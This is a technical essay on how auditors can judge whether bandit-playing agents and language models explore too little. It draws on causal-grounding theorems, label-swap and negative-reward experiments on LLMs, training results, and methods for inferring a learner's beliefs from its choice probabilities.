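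This network was trained with a discount factor of zero but behaves as if training had rewarded it for planning ahead, so an auditor who knew only the discount factor or only the behavior could not reliably infer one from the other. The benchmark therefore needs the discount factor and horizon that the parties want the agent to optimize for, whatever the training algorithm used. If the parties choose these in advance, a designer can't excuse a network's failure to explore by claiming afterward that it heavily discounts future rewards.

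A network trained on 20-step episodes has had no training signal about step 21, so its training distribution also doesn't determine the right behavior there. The networks in Mikulik's experiments still performed well at 30 steps, but an agent that stopped exploring as step 20 approached would have been following its training correctly.

### Beyond the training environment

People usually train an agent in one environment to use it in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict about an agent's choices in a new environment after seeing its behavior and the results of that behavior in the training environment.

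A causal model represents the agent's beliefs as a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a fixed level replaces whatever normally determines it. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected outcome according to its model.

An agent is "grounded" in its training environment if, for every decision it could make, its model assigns the observed variables the same probabilities as the environment does. Such an agent correctly predicts what its actions do in training, but it may still be wrong about why they work, which matters once conditions change.

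In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which the system can't tell apart. A blood-pressure variable is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others. In the new environment, every patient takes a second drug that sets this variable to 1. The table shows whether each patient recovers (1) or not (0), first in training and then with the second drug under two possible models.

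| Patient type | Blood-pressure variable in training | Training: A | Training: B | Model 1 with drug: A | Model 1 with drug: B | Model 2 with drug: A | Model 2 with drug: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

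Both models fit all the training data, in which treatment B is better. With the second drug, B is still better under the first model, but A is better under the second. An observer who has seen only the training environment can't tell which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose with the second drug.

Across such models, B's overall advantage over A can range from −0.4 to 0.8. For types 1 and 4, the second drug changes nothing, and B's advantage among them adds 0.2 to its overall average. The other 60 percent of patients are in a situation that never arose in training. If all of them recover with A and none with B, B's overall advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If all of them recover with B and none with A, it is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer could rule out A only if B's advantage were positive throughout this range, and rule out B only if it were negative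 throughout, so the observer can rule out neither.

Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a general test. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the intervention sets a variable Z to z, and the agent has no further information about the case. The observer can rule out decision d* if, for some other decision d,

P_d(z) · E_d[ Y | z ] − ( P_d*(z) · E_d*[ Y | z ] + 1 − P_d*(z) ) > 0

Here Y is the outcome, and the subscripts show which decision the agent makes. The first term uses the worst case for d wherever Z was not already z, and the part in parentheses uses the best case for d*. Bellot and colleagues prove that the test is exact, so if no alternative d passes it, some grounded model makes d* optimal. The full theorem also covers agents that see further information before deciding.

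Real networks are at best approximately grounded, which weakens the predictions further. If the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the two bounds in the medical example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88.

### Exploration in a changed environment

The same test applies to an agent that stops exploring after its environment changes. Suppose a designer trains an agent on the ten-round game, in which the risky arm is good in half of the sessions. Trying it at once earns 7.25 coins on average, and never trying it earns 5. A lamp is on in a fraction s of the sessions, regardless of the arm's quality. The operator then keeps the lamp on permanently, and the agent stops trying the risky arm.

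For simplicity, we can treat the whole plan as one decision and divide the totals by ten so that they lie between 0 and 1. The test then rules out "never try" only if s is above about 0.82. If the lamp was on less often than that, the agent may have learned a model in which forcing it on makes the risky arm worthless and the safe arm highly rewarding. Not exploring would be optimal under that model, even though the model fits the training data perfectly.

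Agreed facts about the new environment lower this threshold for s. If the parties accept that the lamp can't affect the safe arm, the threshold falls to 0.69. If they also accept that the agent can always return to the safe arm after a loss, a trial can lose at most half a coin, and the threshold falls to 0.18. As with the dogmatic prior, ruling out permanent punishment makes it much easier to show that an agent should have explored.

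An agent's decisions are hardest to predict when it knows that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case no amount of training data lets an observer rule out any decision. An auditor who tests an agent for under-exploration in a vaguely described new environment must therefore argue about the prior again.

Their results also assume that the data cover every decision and outcome with positive probability, which they say is reasonable if the agent spends some time exploring first. But when an agent has never tried an arm, whether it should explore is the question in dispute. The designer can supply the missing data by making the agent act at random during training, as Rentschler and Roberts did. Training in several environments also helps, because an agent grounded in all of them has fewer models to choose from. If the designer forces the lamp on in some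 training sessions, a grounded agent must know what each plan earns in those sessions, and the auditor can calculate directly whether the agent should try the risky arm.

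## Language models that explore too little

Nobody can write down the distribution of text that a language model learned from, so an auditor can't use it as the prior. If the model settles on the first arm it tries, its designer can say that training on that text gave it beliefs under which exploring wasn't worthwhile. Those beliefs may be sensible, because the arms in a prompt usually have names, and names in ordinary text are usually informative.

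### A finding with exceptions

The finding that language models explore too little dates to a 2024 paper by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues. As *When Greedy Wins* summarizes it, most models favored arms that had already given high rewards and neglected the others, although GPT-4 played better with careful prompting. The paper also measured how often a model chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far (the greedy choice) and how often it never returns to the best arm after a given pull. Later studies adopted both measures.

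Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a rule that scores each arm by its average payoff plus random noise divided by (k + 1)^α, where k is the number of times the player has pulled that arm. In theory the best α is 0.5, which cuts the noise to a quarter of its initial size after 15 pulls. An α below 0.5 means too much exploration, and one above it means too little. The fitted α was near zero for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their choices stayed about as random as at the start. It was 0.288 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 0.391 when the model could reason at length before answering. Only o3-mini had an α above 0.5.

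These models, like most in the studies below, are older or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. Some models explore too little on some tasks, but it is too broad to say that language models are greedy. The dispute with the designer is about the cases where a model explores too little.

### Changing only the labels

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much the names of the arms matter. Their game has three arms, with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and lasts ten turns. In the main experiments the rewards have no noise, so one pull reveals an arm's exact reward. The prompt includes the number of turns, an instruction to maximize total reward, and the number of times the model has chosen each arm, with that arm's average reward.

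The researchers used four kinds of labels: ranks such as "Highest Reward", adjectives such as "excellent" and "awful", names that require world knowledge to interpret (a flannel shirt or a tank top for a customer in a cold climate), and random strings. They tested the first three kinds in a helpful version and a misleading version, which swapped the labels of the best and worst arms.

They measured regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best arm, on a scale where always choosing the worst arm scores 1. A player that tries each arm once and then stays with the one that did best scores 0.15. So does UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with a larger bonus the less it has pulled that arm. The table shows regret when the task was to recommend clothes, with the helpful version first.

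| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| World knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Qwen3 tried all three arms in every run with random strings, but usually tried only one with ranks. This worked perfectly when the ranks were right and very badly when they were wrong. OLMo tried only 1.2 arms on average even with random strings, but 2.5 when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem. Gemini nearly always tried every arm, except when it could apply its knowledge of clothes and weather. It explored less thoroughly in a version with five arms, where misleading ranks raised its regret in the bandit scenario to 0.60.

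Each figure averages only ten runs, so small differences mean little. The researchers limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning but let Gemini reason freely, which may explain part of Gemini's advantage.

A Bayesian who reads "Highest Reward" on an arm has some reason to believe it, so Austin and colleagues are too strict when they count any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven play. But playing only that arm is justified only if the labels are very likely to be right. A more cautious plan is to try the top-ranked arm, then the middle one, and go on to the last only if the middle one beat the first. Over ten turns, this plan has a regret of 0.05 if the ranks are right and 0.15 if they are swapped, while playing only the top-ranked arm has a regret of 0 if they are right and 1 if they are swapped. Playing only the top-ranked arm is therefore better than the cautious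 plan only if the ranks are right with a probability above 94 percent. With a hundred turns, the threshold is 99.5 percent.

### What a single prior has to explain

Some prior will nearly always fit a model's choices under one set of labels. Changing the labels is a harder test because the model's weights stay the same, so one prior over labels and rewards has to account for its behavior in every version. The helpful and misleading versions also look alike until the first reward arrives, so the designer can't say that the model expected a different task in each.

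If the designer declares the prior before the experiment, the results can refute the defense. They would do so if the model's behavior changed with something the prior treats as irrelevant, or if it stayed the same after the model received information that should change it.

One experiment by Austin and colleagues comes close to the second pattern. They added a warning to the prompt that action names may mislead and need not correlate with reward. In the clothing task with swapped ranks, the warning lowered OLMo's regret only from 1.00 to 0.87 and Qwen3's from 0.90 to 0.78. A designer who defends this behavior by appealing to the models' trust in the labels has to claim that the models usually stayed more than 94 percent sure of them after reading the warning. In a farming version of the task, the same warning cut OLMo's regret from 0.91 to 0.43. The designer therefore also needs a prior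 under which OLMo would keep trusting the label "Highest Reward" in the clothing task but not in the farming task.

When the researchers also told the models to make sure to explore, regret in the clothing task fell to 0.25 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen3. The added instruction contains no information about clothes. This result is weaker evidence against the defense, though, because a designer can say the instruction changed the model's goal but not its beliefs.

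In one sample of its reasoning, Gemini relied on misleading clothing labels despite evidence against them. The customer was in a cold climate. Gemini had seen average rewards of 25 from the flannel shirt and 50 from a midweight T-shirt, and had never tried the tank top, which had a reward of 75. It dismissed the tank top as unsuitable for the cold, then chose the flannel shirt again because its true average might be higher. The prompt listed only averages and counts, so a prior under which rewards are very noisy could justify trying the flannel shirt again. But the lighter of the two shirts had done better so far, and Gemini still ruled out the tank top, the lightest of the three, without trying it.

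### Rewards below zero

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the arms' payoffs became −25, −50 and −75. Over a fixed ten turns, this lowers every policy's total by exactly 1,000, so it can't change which policy is best in any given environment, but it changed the models' behavior a great deal. In the bandit scenario with misleading ranks, Qwen3 went from trying 1.7 arms to all three, and its regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. With helpful ranks, its regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15 because it now checked arms it could have ignored.

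A prior can explain this too. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge rewards against a scale they learned from text. A player who expects untried arms to yield about zero has reason to stay with an arm after a first reward of 25 and to leave it after −25. The result is therefore compatible with the defense, but the designer must then commit to a particular kind of prior, which an auditor can test further.

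To see how, suppose that untried arms have normally distributed payoffs with mean zero and standard deviation s, that pulls have no noise, and that nine pulls remain after a first reward of r. Trying another arm gives up r on average, and the player can then keep the better arm for the last eight pulls. If x is the payoff of the new arm, the trial is worthwhile when

8 · E[ max(x − r, 0) ] > r

which holds as long as r is below about 0.86s. Staying after a reward of 25 therefore requires s to be below about 29, while a prior with s = 10 predicts that the player will explore after any reward up to 8.6.

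The researchers ran almost exactly this test. They forced the first pull, set its payoff to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the chance of switching dropped sharply as the payoff rose past zero. Under a prior with s = 10, they would switch across the whole range. To explain this drop, the designer has to claim either that the models expected payoffs within a fraction of a point of zero, or that they looked only one pull ahead, although the prompt asked for the highest total over all the turns.

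The designer's one remaining defense is that the models may have expected the other arms to give rewards below zero, because the forced pull was always on the arm with the most attractive label. An auditor could test this by repeating the experiment with only random strings as labels. The models' response to the size of the first reward was also irregular. If the arms are independent, a higher first reward can never make switching more attractive, so if switching reliably rose and fell as the reward increased, that would count against every prior with independent arms. With 20 runs per value, the irregularity may just be noise.

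Behavior can also change for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as arithmetic errors, which a designer can't justify with a prior. *When Greedy Wins* reports that a model trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1 made systematic mistakes in simple sums with negative numbers, and then often disregarded its own results.

### Trained to play bandits

That paper, from September 2025, tests whether training fixes the problem. It trains Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits in episodes of 50 pulls. In supervised training, the models imitate worked examples of a UCB calculation. In reinforcement training, they earn a reward for each choice. The paper compares three rewards: the arm's actual payoff, a score based on the arm's true average, and a point for choosing the arm that UCB would choose.

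They then tested the models on 64 episodes of 300 pulls. The table shows the larger model's results on bandits with normally distributed payoffs. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the player never chose the best arm after pull 50.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Never again after pull 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0.0% |
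| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| Supervised training | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement, actual payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement, matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |

Before training, this model made the greedy choice, the arm with the highest average, in only 65 percent of pulls, and it lost reward by pulling other arms. Training made it much better on average, and the version rewarded for matching UCB even outperformed UCB. But that version also gave up on the best arm more often than UCB did. The evidence for this difference is thin, since it happened in five of 64 episodes (7.8 percent) for the model and two (3.1 percent) for UCB. There is clearer evidence that, within each episode, the trained models tended to choose the best arm either almost always or almost never.

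The models' written reasoning suggests why. UCB's bonus for an arm grows with the logarithm of the total number of pulls, so a neglected arm eventually gets pulled again. The model rewarded for matching UCB came to use a similar formula in which the bonus depends only on how often it has pulled that arm. With the researchers' settings, UCB gives an arm with two pulls a bonus of 0.54 at pull 10 and 0.84 at pull 300. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.37 however often the other arms are pulled.

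The training signal did little to discourage this. UCB makes the greedy choice in 95 percent of pulls over 300 rounds, so a greedy model can get most of the reward for imitating it. The designer could argue that the model learned from 50-pull episodes, in which giving up on an arm loses less reward. The prompt also didn't include the number of pulls remaining, so neither the designer nor the auditor can identify a horizon that the model should have used.

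### People and models on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues used two experiments that psychologists had already run with people. In the first, 45 people each played 20 games with two arms and ten pulls per game, and each model setting played 300 games. People picked the arm with the higher estimated payoff 89 percent of the time, and the models did so between 84 and 96 percent of the time. The differences in regret were equivalent to roughly one wrong choice per game. Exploring too little barely lowers a player's total payoff in a game this short.

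In the second, more demanding experiment, the payoffs of four arms drifted over 300 rounds, so an arm that was poor earlier could become the best. The 31 people who played it had lower regret than every model and every standard algorithm. Reasoning at length brought the models closer to human performance, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. In the fitted choice rules, people gave a bonus to arms whose value had become uncertain, while models without built-in reasoning generally avoided such arms. Many models were also greediest around round 50, as UCB is. Zhang and colleagues think the models at first treated the payoffs as fixed. That would be a reasonable starting belief, but the later rewards contradict it.

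In both experiments, as in any bandit, a pull earns reward as well as information. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated information from reward. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and the others half the time. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without gaining or losing reward, and then names the biased one. Only that answer counts, so a designer can't excuse poor sampling by saying that the model was impatient or that getting information meant giving up too much reward.

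An optimal player names the right button in 67.8 percent of games. The 46 people who each completed 100 games did so about 61 percent of the time, and the best models did about as well. The researchers split each player's shortfall into a loss from poor sampling and a loss from poor use of the samples. Extended reasoning cut the loss from poor use of the samples by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Models sampled worse than people did in all 36 model settings.

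In this task, the best button to sample is the one most likely to be biased. GPT-5 without extended reasoning fell short because it chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence, not because it was greedy. An auditor who only counted how many buttons it tried might have rated its exploration highly.

### Many good arms

So far, greedy play has looked like something to excuse. But in some tasks it is close to the best a player can do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study bandits with m arms and T pulls, in which the payoff rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A greedy player tries each arm once and then always picks the highest average. Earlier work by Mohsen Bayati and others showed that its expected regret grows no faster than

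m + T/m

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of trying every arm, and the second reflects that the player settles for an arm within roughly 1/m of perfect. With about √T arms the total is around √T, which is near the best possible rate. Greedy play works here because the player can afford to be unfair. If it drops a good arm after an unlucky result, there are plenty of others nearly as good.

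Overman and Bayati prove the same bound for a slightly random player, which picks each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with the arm's average reward and becomes greedier over time. In their simulations with 50,000 pulls and 20 arms, regret was 1,056 for the greedy player, 604 for the slightly random player and 102 for Thompson sampling. With 100 arms, the two simpler players did about as well as Thompson sampling. With 2,000 arms, their regret was slightly lower, at roughly 2,000 compared with 2,148 for Thompson sampling.

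The share of good arms matters as much as the number of arms. Making high payoff rates rarer raised the greedy player's regret over 5,000 pulls from 43 to 389 with 50 arms, and from 266 to 613 with 400 arms.

A prior can also make a greedy player explore. Suppose a player always picks the arm with the highest expected payoff. Under a uniform prior, every untried arm scores 0.5 and the first arm to win rises to 0.67, so the player may stay with it for a long time. If the prior instead has a mean of 0.9 and the weight of one observation, a single loss drops an arm to 0.45, below every untried arm, and the player moves on. A designer who defends greedy play by appealing to the model's prior therefore has to say which prior, because under some priors a greedy player explores a lot.

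### Two arms and bad luck

With few arms, a greedy player can't count on finding another good one. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study players who start with N₀ samples of each of two arms and then always choose the arm with the higher average. They prove that if the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N₀, the probability that the players never choose the better arm is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the initial samples only halves this bound. Because of this failure, regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls, whereas good algorithms keep its growth logarithmic.

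The proof considers the case where the better arm does poorly in its initial samples and the worse arm's average never falls below that level. The player then never returns to the better arm.

The same thing happens to Bayesian players who ignore the value of information. Suppose two arms pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and the player has a uniform prior for each and one sample of each. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm loses and the worse one wins, which leaves their expected payoffs at 1/3 and 2/3. The player then stays with the worse arm until its expected payoff falls to 1/3. The worse arm starts with a lead of three units, which grows by two after each win, shrinks by one after each loss, and reaches zero when the expected payoffs are equal. Let θ be the probability that the lead ever falls one unit below its current level. Then θ = ½ + ½θ³, so θ is about 0.618, and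 the lead never reaches zero with probability 1 − θ³, or about 0.76. The player therefore has at least a 15 percent chance of never trying the better arm again, in which case it loses an average of 0.1 coins per pull.

This failure can happen even when the prior is correct. Banihashem and colleagues also prove a version in which the payoff rates are drawn from the players' prior. The players are customers who read earlier reviews, buy once and leave, so the greedy choice is correct for each of them. A language model that receives a fresh prompt for every pull is in a similar position, unless the prompt tells it to care about later pulls.

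Banihashem and colleagues show that a player who adds a small bonus for uncertainty can still fail. If the bonus is a fixed multiple of 1/√N, where N is the number of samples of the arm, the chance of failure doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer. In *When Greedy Wins*, the model that learned to match UCB on win-or-loss bandits settled on this kind of bonus but didn't apply the formula consistently, so the theorem describes its stated rule better than its actual play. However, a large enough bonus on even a small fraction of choices produces enough data to correct the rest.

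### Facts about the task

Whether greedy play is defensible therefore depends largely on facts the auditor and the designer can check. It is reasonable when arms are plentiful relative to the number of pulls and many are nearly as good as the best, or when labels are reliable enough to replace a trial. Banihashem and colleagues mention another case, in which users differ so much that meeting their needs leads the player to try different arms. Greedy play is hard to defend when there are few arms, many pulls remain and only a trial can reveal an arm's reward. It is even harder to defend when rewards drift, because old trials go out of date.

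The result for many arms doesn't justify OLMo's behavior in the clothing task. The greedy player in that theorem starts by trying every arm once, which gives a regret of 0.15 in this task. OLMo tried only 1.2 of the three arms on average when their names were random strings, so trust in labels can't explain its behavior either. The designer's remaining defense is a claim about the rewards the model expected from untried arms, which an auditor can test by changing the rewards.

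## Reading a bandit learner's beliefs from its choices

Changing an agent's rewards or labels tests one claimed belief at a time. If the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on its beliefs, an observer may be able to infer those beliefs from the probabilities. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) does this for a bandit learner whose rewards the observer never sees. The method uses the learner's probability of picking each arm to compute how much better it believes one arm is than another. The observer doesn't need to know the learner's horizon or discount factor, but only because the method assumes a decision rule that has neither.

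### Thompson sampling

The best-known rule of this kind is Thompson sampling, from Thompson's 1933 paper. Before each pull, the learner draws one possible payoff rate for each arm from its posterior, then plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms and uniform priors. The learner has seen 600 wins in 1,000 pulls of the first arm, 400 wins in 1,000 pulls of the second and 2 wins in 5 pulls of the third. Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never. The second and third arms have the same average, but only the third could plausibly be better than the first.

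The probabilities thus depend on both the expected payoffs and the learner's uncertainty, and an observer who wants to infer the expected payoffs has to separate them from the uncertainty. No simple formula does this for exact Thompson sampling with many arms, so Petriconi and colleagues use a family of rules that approximate Thompson sampling.

### From probabilities to beliefs

Suppose the learner's belief about arm a's average payoff is a normal distribution with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. The assumed rule picks the arm with probability

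qₐ = v( (μₐ − κ) / σₐ )

Here v is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is a threshold shared by all arms, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest version, v is the standard normal distribution function Φ, and qₐ is the learner's probability that arm a's average reward exceeds κ. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) developed this version in *LITE* and interpret κ as a fixed stand-in for the unknown reward of the best arm.

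The observer inverts the rule in four steps:

1. Apply the inverse of v to each probability. The result, zₐ = v⁻¹(qₐ), equals (μₐ − κ)/σₐ.
2. Compute σₐ. With normal beliefs and normal noise, it depends on how often the learner has pulled the arms but not on what they paid. If the arms are independent, σₐ² = 1/(1/s² + N/α²), where s is the prior standard deviation, N the number of pulls of that arm and α the standard deviation of the noise.
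3. Multiply zₐ by σₐ to get μₐ − κ.
4. Subtract the result for arm a from the result for a reference arm r. The threshold cancels, leaving the believed gap, μᵣ − μₐ = zᵣσᵣ − zₐσₐ.

Petriconi and colleagues take as the reference the arm that the learner pulled most often over the whole record.

Suppose a learner's beliefs about the payoffs of two arms each have a standard deviation of 1, and it picks the arms with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. Since Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524 and Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.524, the learner believes the first arm pays about 1.05 more. Now suppose the learner started with those standard deviations but has since pulled the first arm 99 times and the second 3 times, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviations of its beliefs are then 0.1 and 0.5, and the same probabilities imply a gap of only 0.31.

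With more than two arms, a learner may more often pick an arm it believes to be worse. Suppose it picks arm A 20 percent of the time, arm B 30 percent and arm C 50 percent, with standard deviations of 0.1 for A and 1 for B. By the formula, A's expected payoff is 0.08 below the threshold and B's is 0.52 below it. The learner still picks B more often than A because B is more likely to turn out very good.

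### Less exploration, less evidence

In the first two-arm example, estimating the larger probability as 0.705 instead of 0.70 moves the inferred gap by about 0.03. If the learner picks the first arm with probability 0.99, the inferred gap is about 4.65, and the same error of 0.005 moves it by up to about 0.5. The normal distribution function is nearly flat far from its center, so a large change in belief there hardly changes the choice probability. If the learner always picks the same arm, the formula gives an infinite gap.

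This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a sample of choices estimates a probability near 1 more precisely than one near 0.70. With 500 choices under an unchanged policy, the standard error of the gap is about 0.12 when the probability is 0.70 and 0.33 when it is 0.99. But a sample may contain no pulls of the neglected arm, in which case it sets no upper limit on the gap. If the learner picks that arm 1 percent of the time, this happens in 37 percent of samples of 100 choices.

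An agent's choices reveal least about its beliefs after it has stopped exploring, which is when an auditor is most likely to ask about them. Records from the exploration phase are the most informative, so the auditor should have the designer log the agent's choices, or preferably its choice probabilities, from the start.

The learner's beliefs about an arm it abandoned early are especially hard to infer, because that arm's standard deviation stays large and errors in the inferred gap grow in proportion to the standard deviations. If the learner in the example has pulled each arm 99 times and now picks the first with probability 0.99, an error of 0.005 in that probability changes the inferred gap by at most 0.05. If it has pulled the second arm only 3 times, the same error can change the gap by 0.15.

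### Estimating the probabilities

A single choice doesn't reveal how likely the learner was to make it. Petriconi and colleagues therefore study learners that update their beliefs only between batches of pulls, so that the observer can count how often each arm appears within a batch. An auditor of a software agent could instead restore a saved state and repeat the same decision many times. Petriconi and colleagues simulate something similar by drawing up to 500 extra choices per round that don't affect the learner.

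If no estimated probability is off by more than η, the error in the gap is at most

(σᵣ + σₐ) · c · η

where c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range where the probabilities could lie. For Φ, the slope is about 2.9 at a probability of 0.30, 5.7 at 0.10 and 37.5 at 0.01.

To control the slope, Petriconi and colleagues count only "relevant" rounds, in which the learner picks an arm other than the reference and both arms have probability at least γ. They add up the errors in these rounds and divide by the total number of rounds, T. Their theorem bounds this average by cη times a quantity that shrinks toward zero as T grows, provided the learner's regret grows more slowly than T.

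The average error counts irrelevant rounds as having no error, so a low average doesn't mean that the learner's late beliefs become easy to read. If 100 of 2,000 rounds are relevant and the error in those rounds averages 0.2, the overall average is 0.01. Petriconi and colleagues report both averages and warn that the very small overall errors with eight arms mainly reflect how few rounds are relevant.

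The guarantees also require a lot of data. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, the formula gives η = 0.094 at 95 percent confidence for batches of 500, and η = 0.043 for batches of 2,000. Since γ must be more than twice η, the guarantees for batches of 500 exclude any arm that the learner picks less than about 19 percent of the time. Larger batches give better estimates, but the learner then updates its beliefs less often.

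In the simulations, the method recovers the believed gaps to numerical precision when the observer knows the exact probabilities and the exact rule. Petriconi and colleagues also applied it to learners that follow other rules, including Thompson sampling. As these learners settled on one arm, the overall error fell, but the average error in relevant rounds leveled off above zero. With two arms, this average error was smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling, another randomized algorithm. These results cover only runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed close enough to the assumed rule for the theorem to apply, and in one test with eight arms, only three Maillard runs met that condition.

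### What the observer has to know

The observer must know the prior variances (and any correlations between arms), the noise and, at least approximately, the decision rule. Halving the assumed standard deviations halves the inferred gap, from 1.05 to 0.52 for the learner that picks its arms with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30.

If the observer is wrong only about the learner's prior, the error in the inferred beliefs shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more. With a noise standard deviation of 1, prior standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 lead to posterior standard deviations of 0.100 and 0.099 after 99 pulls. Petriconi and colleagues simulated this kind of error by multiplying the assumed prior variance of one arm by factors from one quarter to four. The errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank later, but the early rounds are also when the learner's choices reveal the most about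 its beliefs.

If the observer overestimates both the prior and noise standard deviations by a factor of two, their estimate of the learner's posterior standard deviation will stay at double the correct value, however many pulls they see. A learner in a world where all payoffs are half as large would make the same choices, so the observer needs information besides the record of choices to set the scale, such as an arm with a known payment.

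The inferred gap also depends on the assumed rule. For two arms, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives the exact probability that Thompson sampling picks the first arm as Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²) ). Petriconi and colleagues' family also includes a version with a different function, Ψ. As *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) explains, this version chooses the probabilities that maximize the average of μₐ + σₐ√(−2 ln qₐ), so it adds a bonus for uncertain arms and for arms that the learner rarely picks. With standard deviations of 1, the three rules imply these gaps:

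| Choice probabilities | Exact Thompson sampling | Φ version | Ψ version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.81 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 9.62 |

The Φ and Ψ versions both approximate Thompson sampling, yet the largest inferred gap is 1.7 times the smallest in the first row and nearly three times the smallest in the last. Not knowing the exact rule therefore also causes the most error when the learner has almost stopped exploring.

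An observer has to know something about the learner's rule for choosing actions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret per round goes to zero can learn which action is best, but can't in general recover how much better it is. If the learner follows a Boltzmann rule, the exponential formula economists use for human choices, with a known degree of randomness, the observer can learn more. When the learner's estimates converge to the true rewards, the observer can recover those rewards from the choice frequencies, apart from an added constant.

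Even with a known rule, a single round can't refute the model, because any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 imply some set of gaps. But the model can be tested across rounds. If the arms are independent and the learner pulls only arm A for a while, its beliefs about B and C shouldn't change. Suppose it starts out choosing A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and B and C both have standard deviations of 1. Under the Φ version, if good results raise A's probability to 0.60, B's must fall to about 0.24 and C's to about 0.16. An auditor who can repeat decisions from saved states could check this without seeing any rewards. If the learner became more likely to choose C than B, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

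### Believed rewards and true rewards

Earlier work on inverse bandits mostly aimed to recover the arms' true payoffs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) defines the inverse bandit problem as inferring the payoffs from the pulls of a person who is still learning them. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the moment when a learner gives up on an arm can reveal how bad the arm is.

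One bandit learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average reward falls more than 2√(2 ln T / n) behind the leader's, where T is the number of rounds in the game and n is the number of times each remaining arm has been pulled. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 1,000 pulls is therefore about 0.27 worse than the best arm, and one dropped after 2,000 pulls is about 0.19 worse. An observer who doesn't know the constants in the rule can infer these gaps only up to a common scale.

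Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every learner and every estimation method. For arms that pay one coin or nothing, with payoff rates between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected error in an inferior arm's estimated payoff can't always be below

(1/16) · min( 1/√E[N], 1 )

where E[N] is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm. Even an observer who saw every reward would face a limit of this kind, because N noisy results determine an average only to within about 1/√N. Efficient learners pull inferior arms a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the game's length. Extending the game from a thousand rounds to a million then doubles those pulls and lowers the limit by only about 30 percent.

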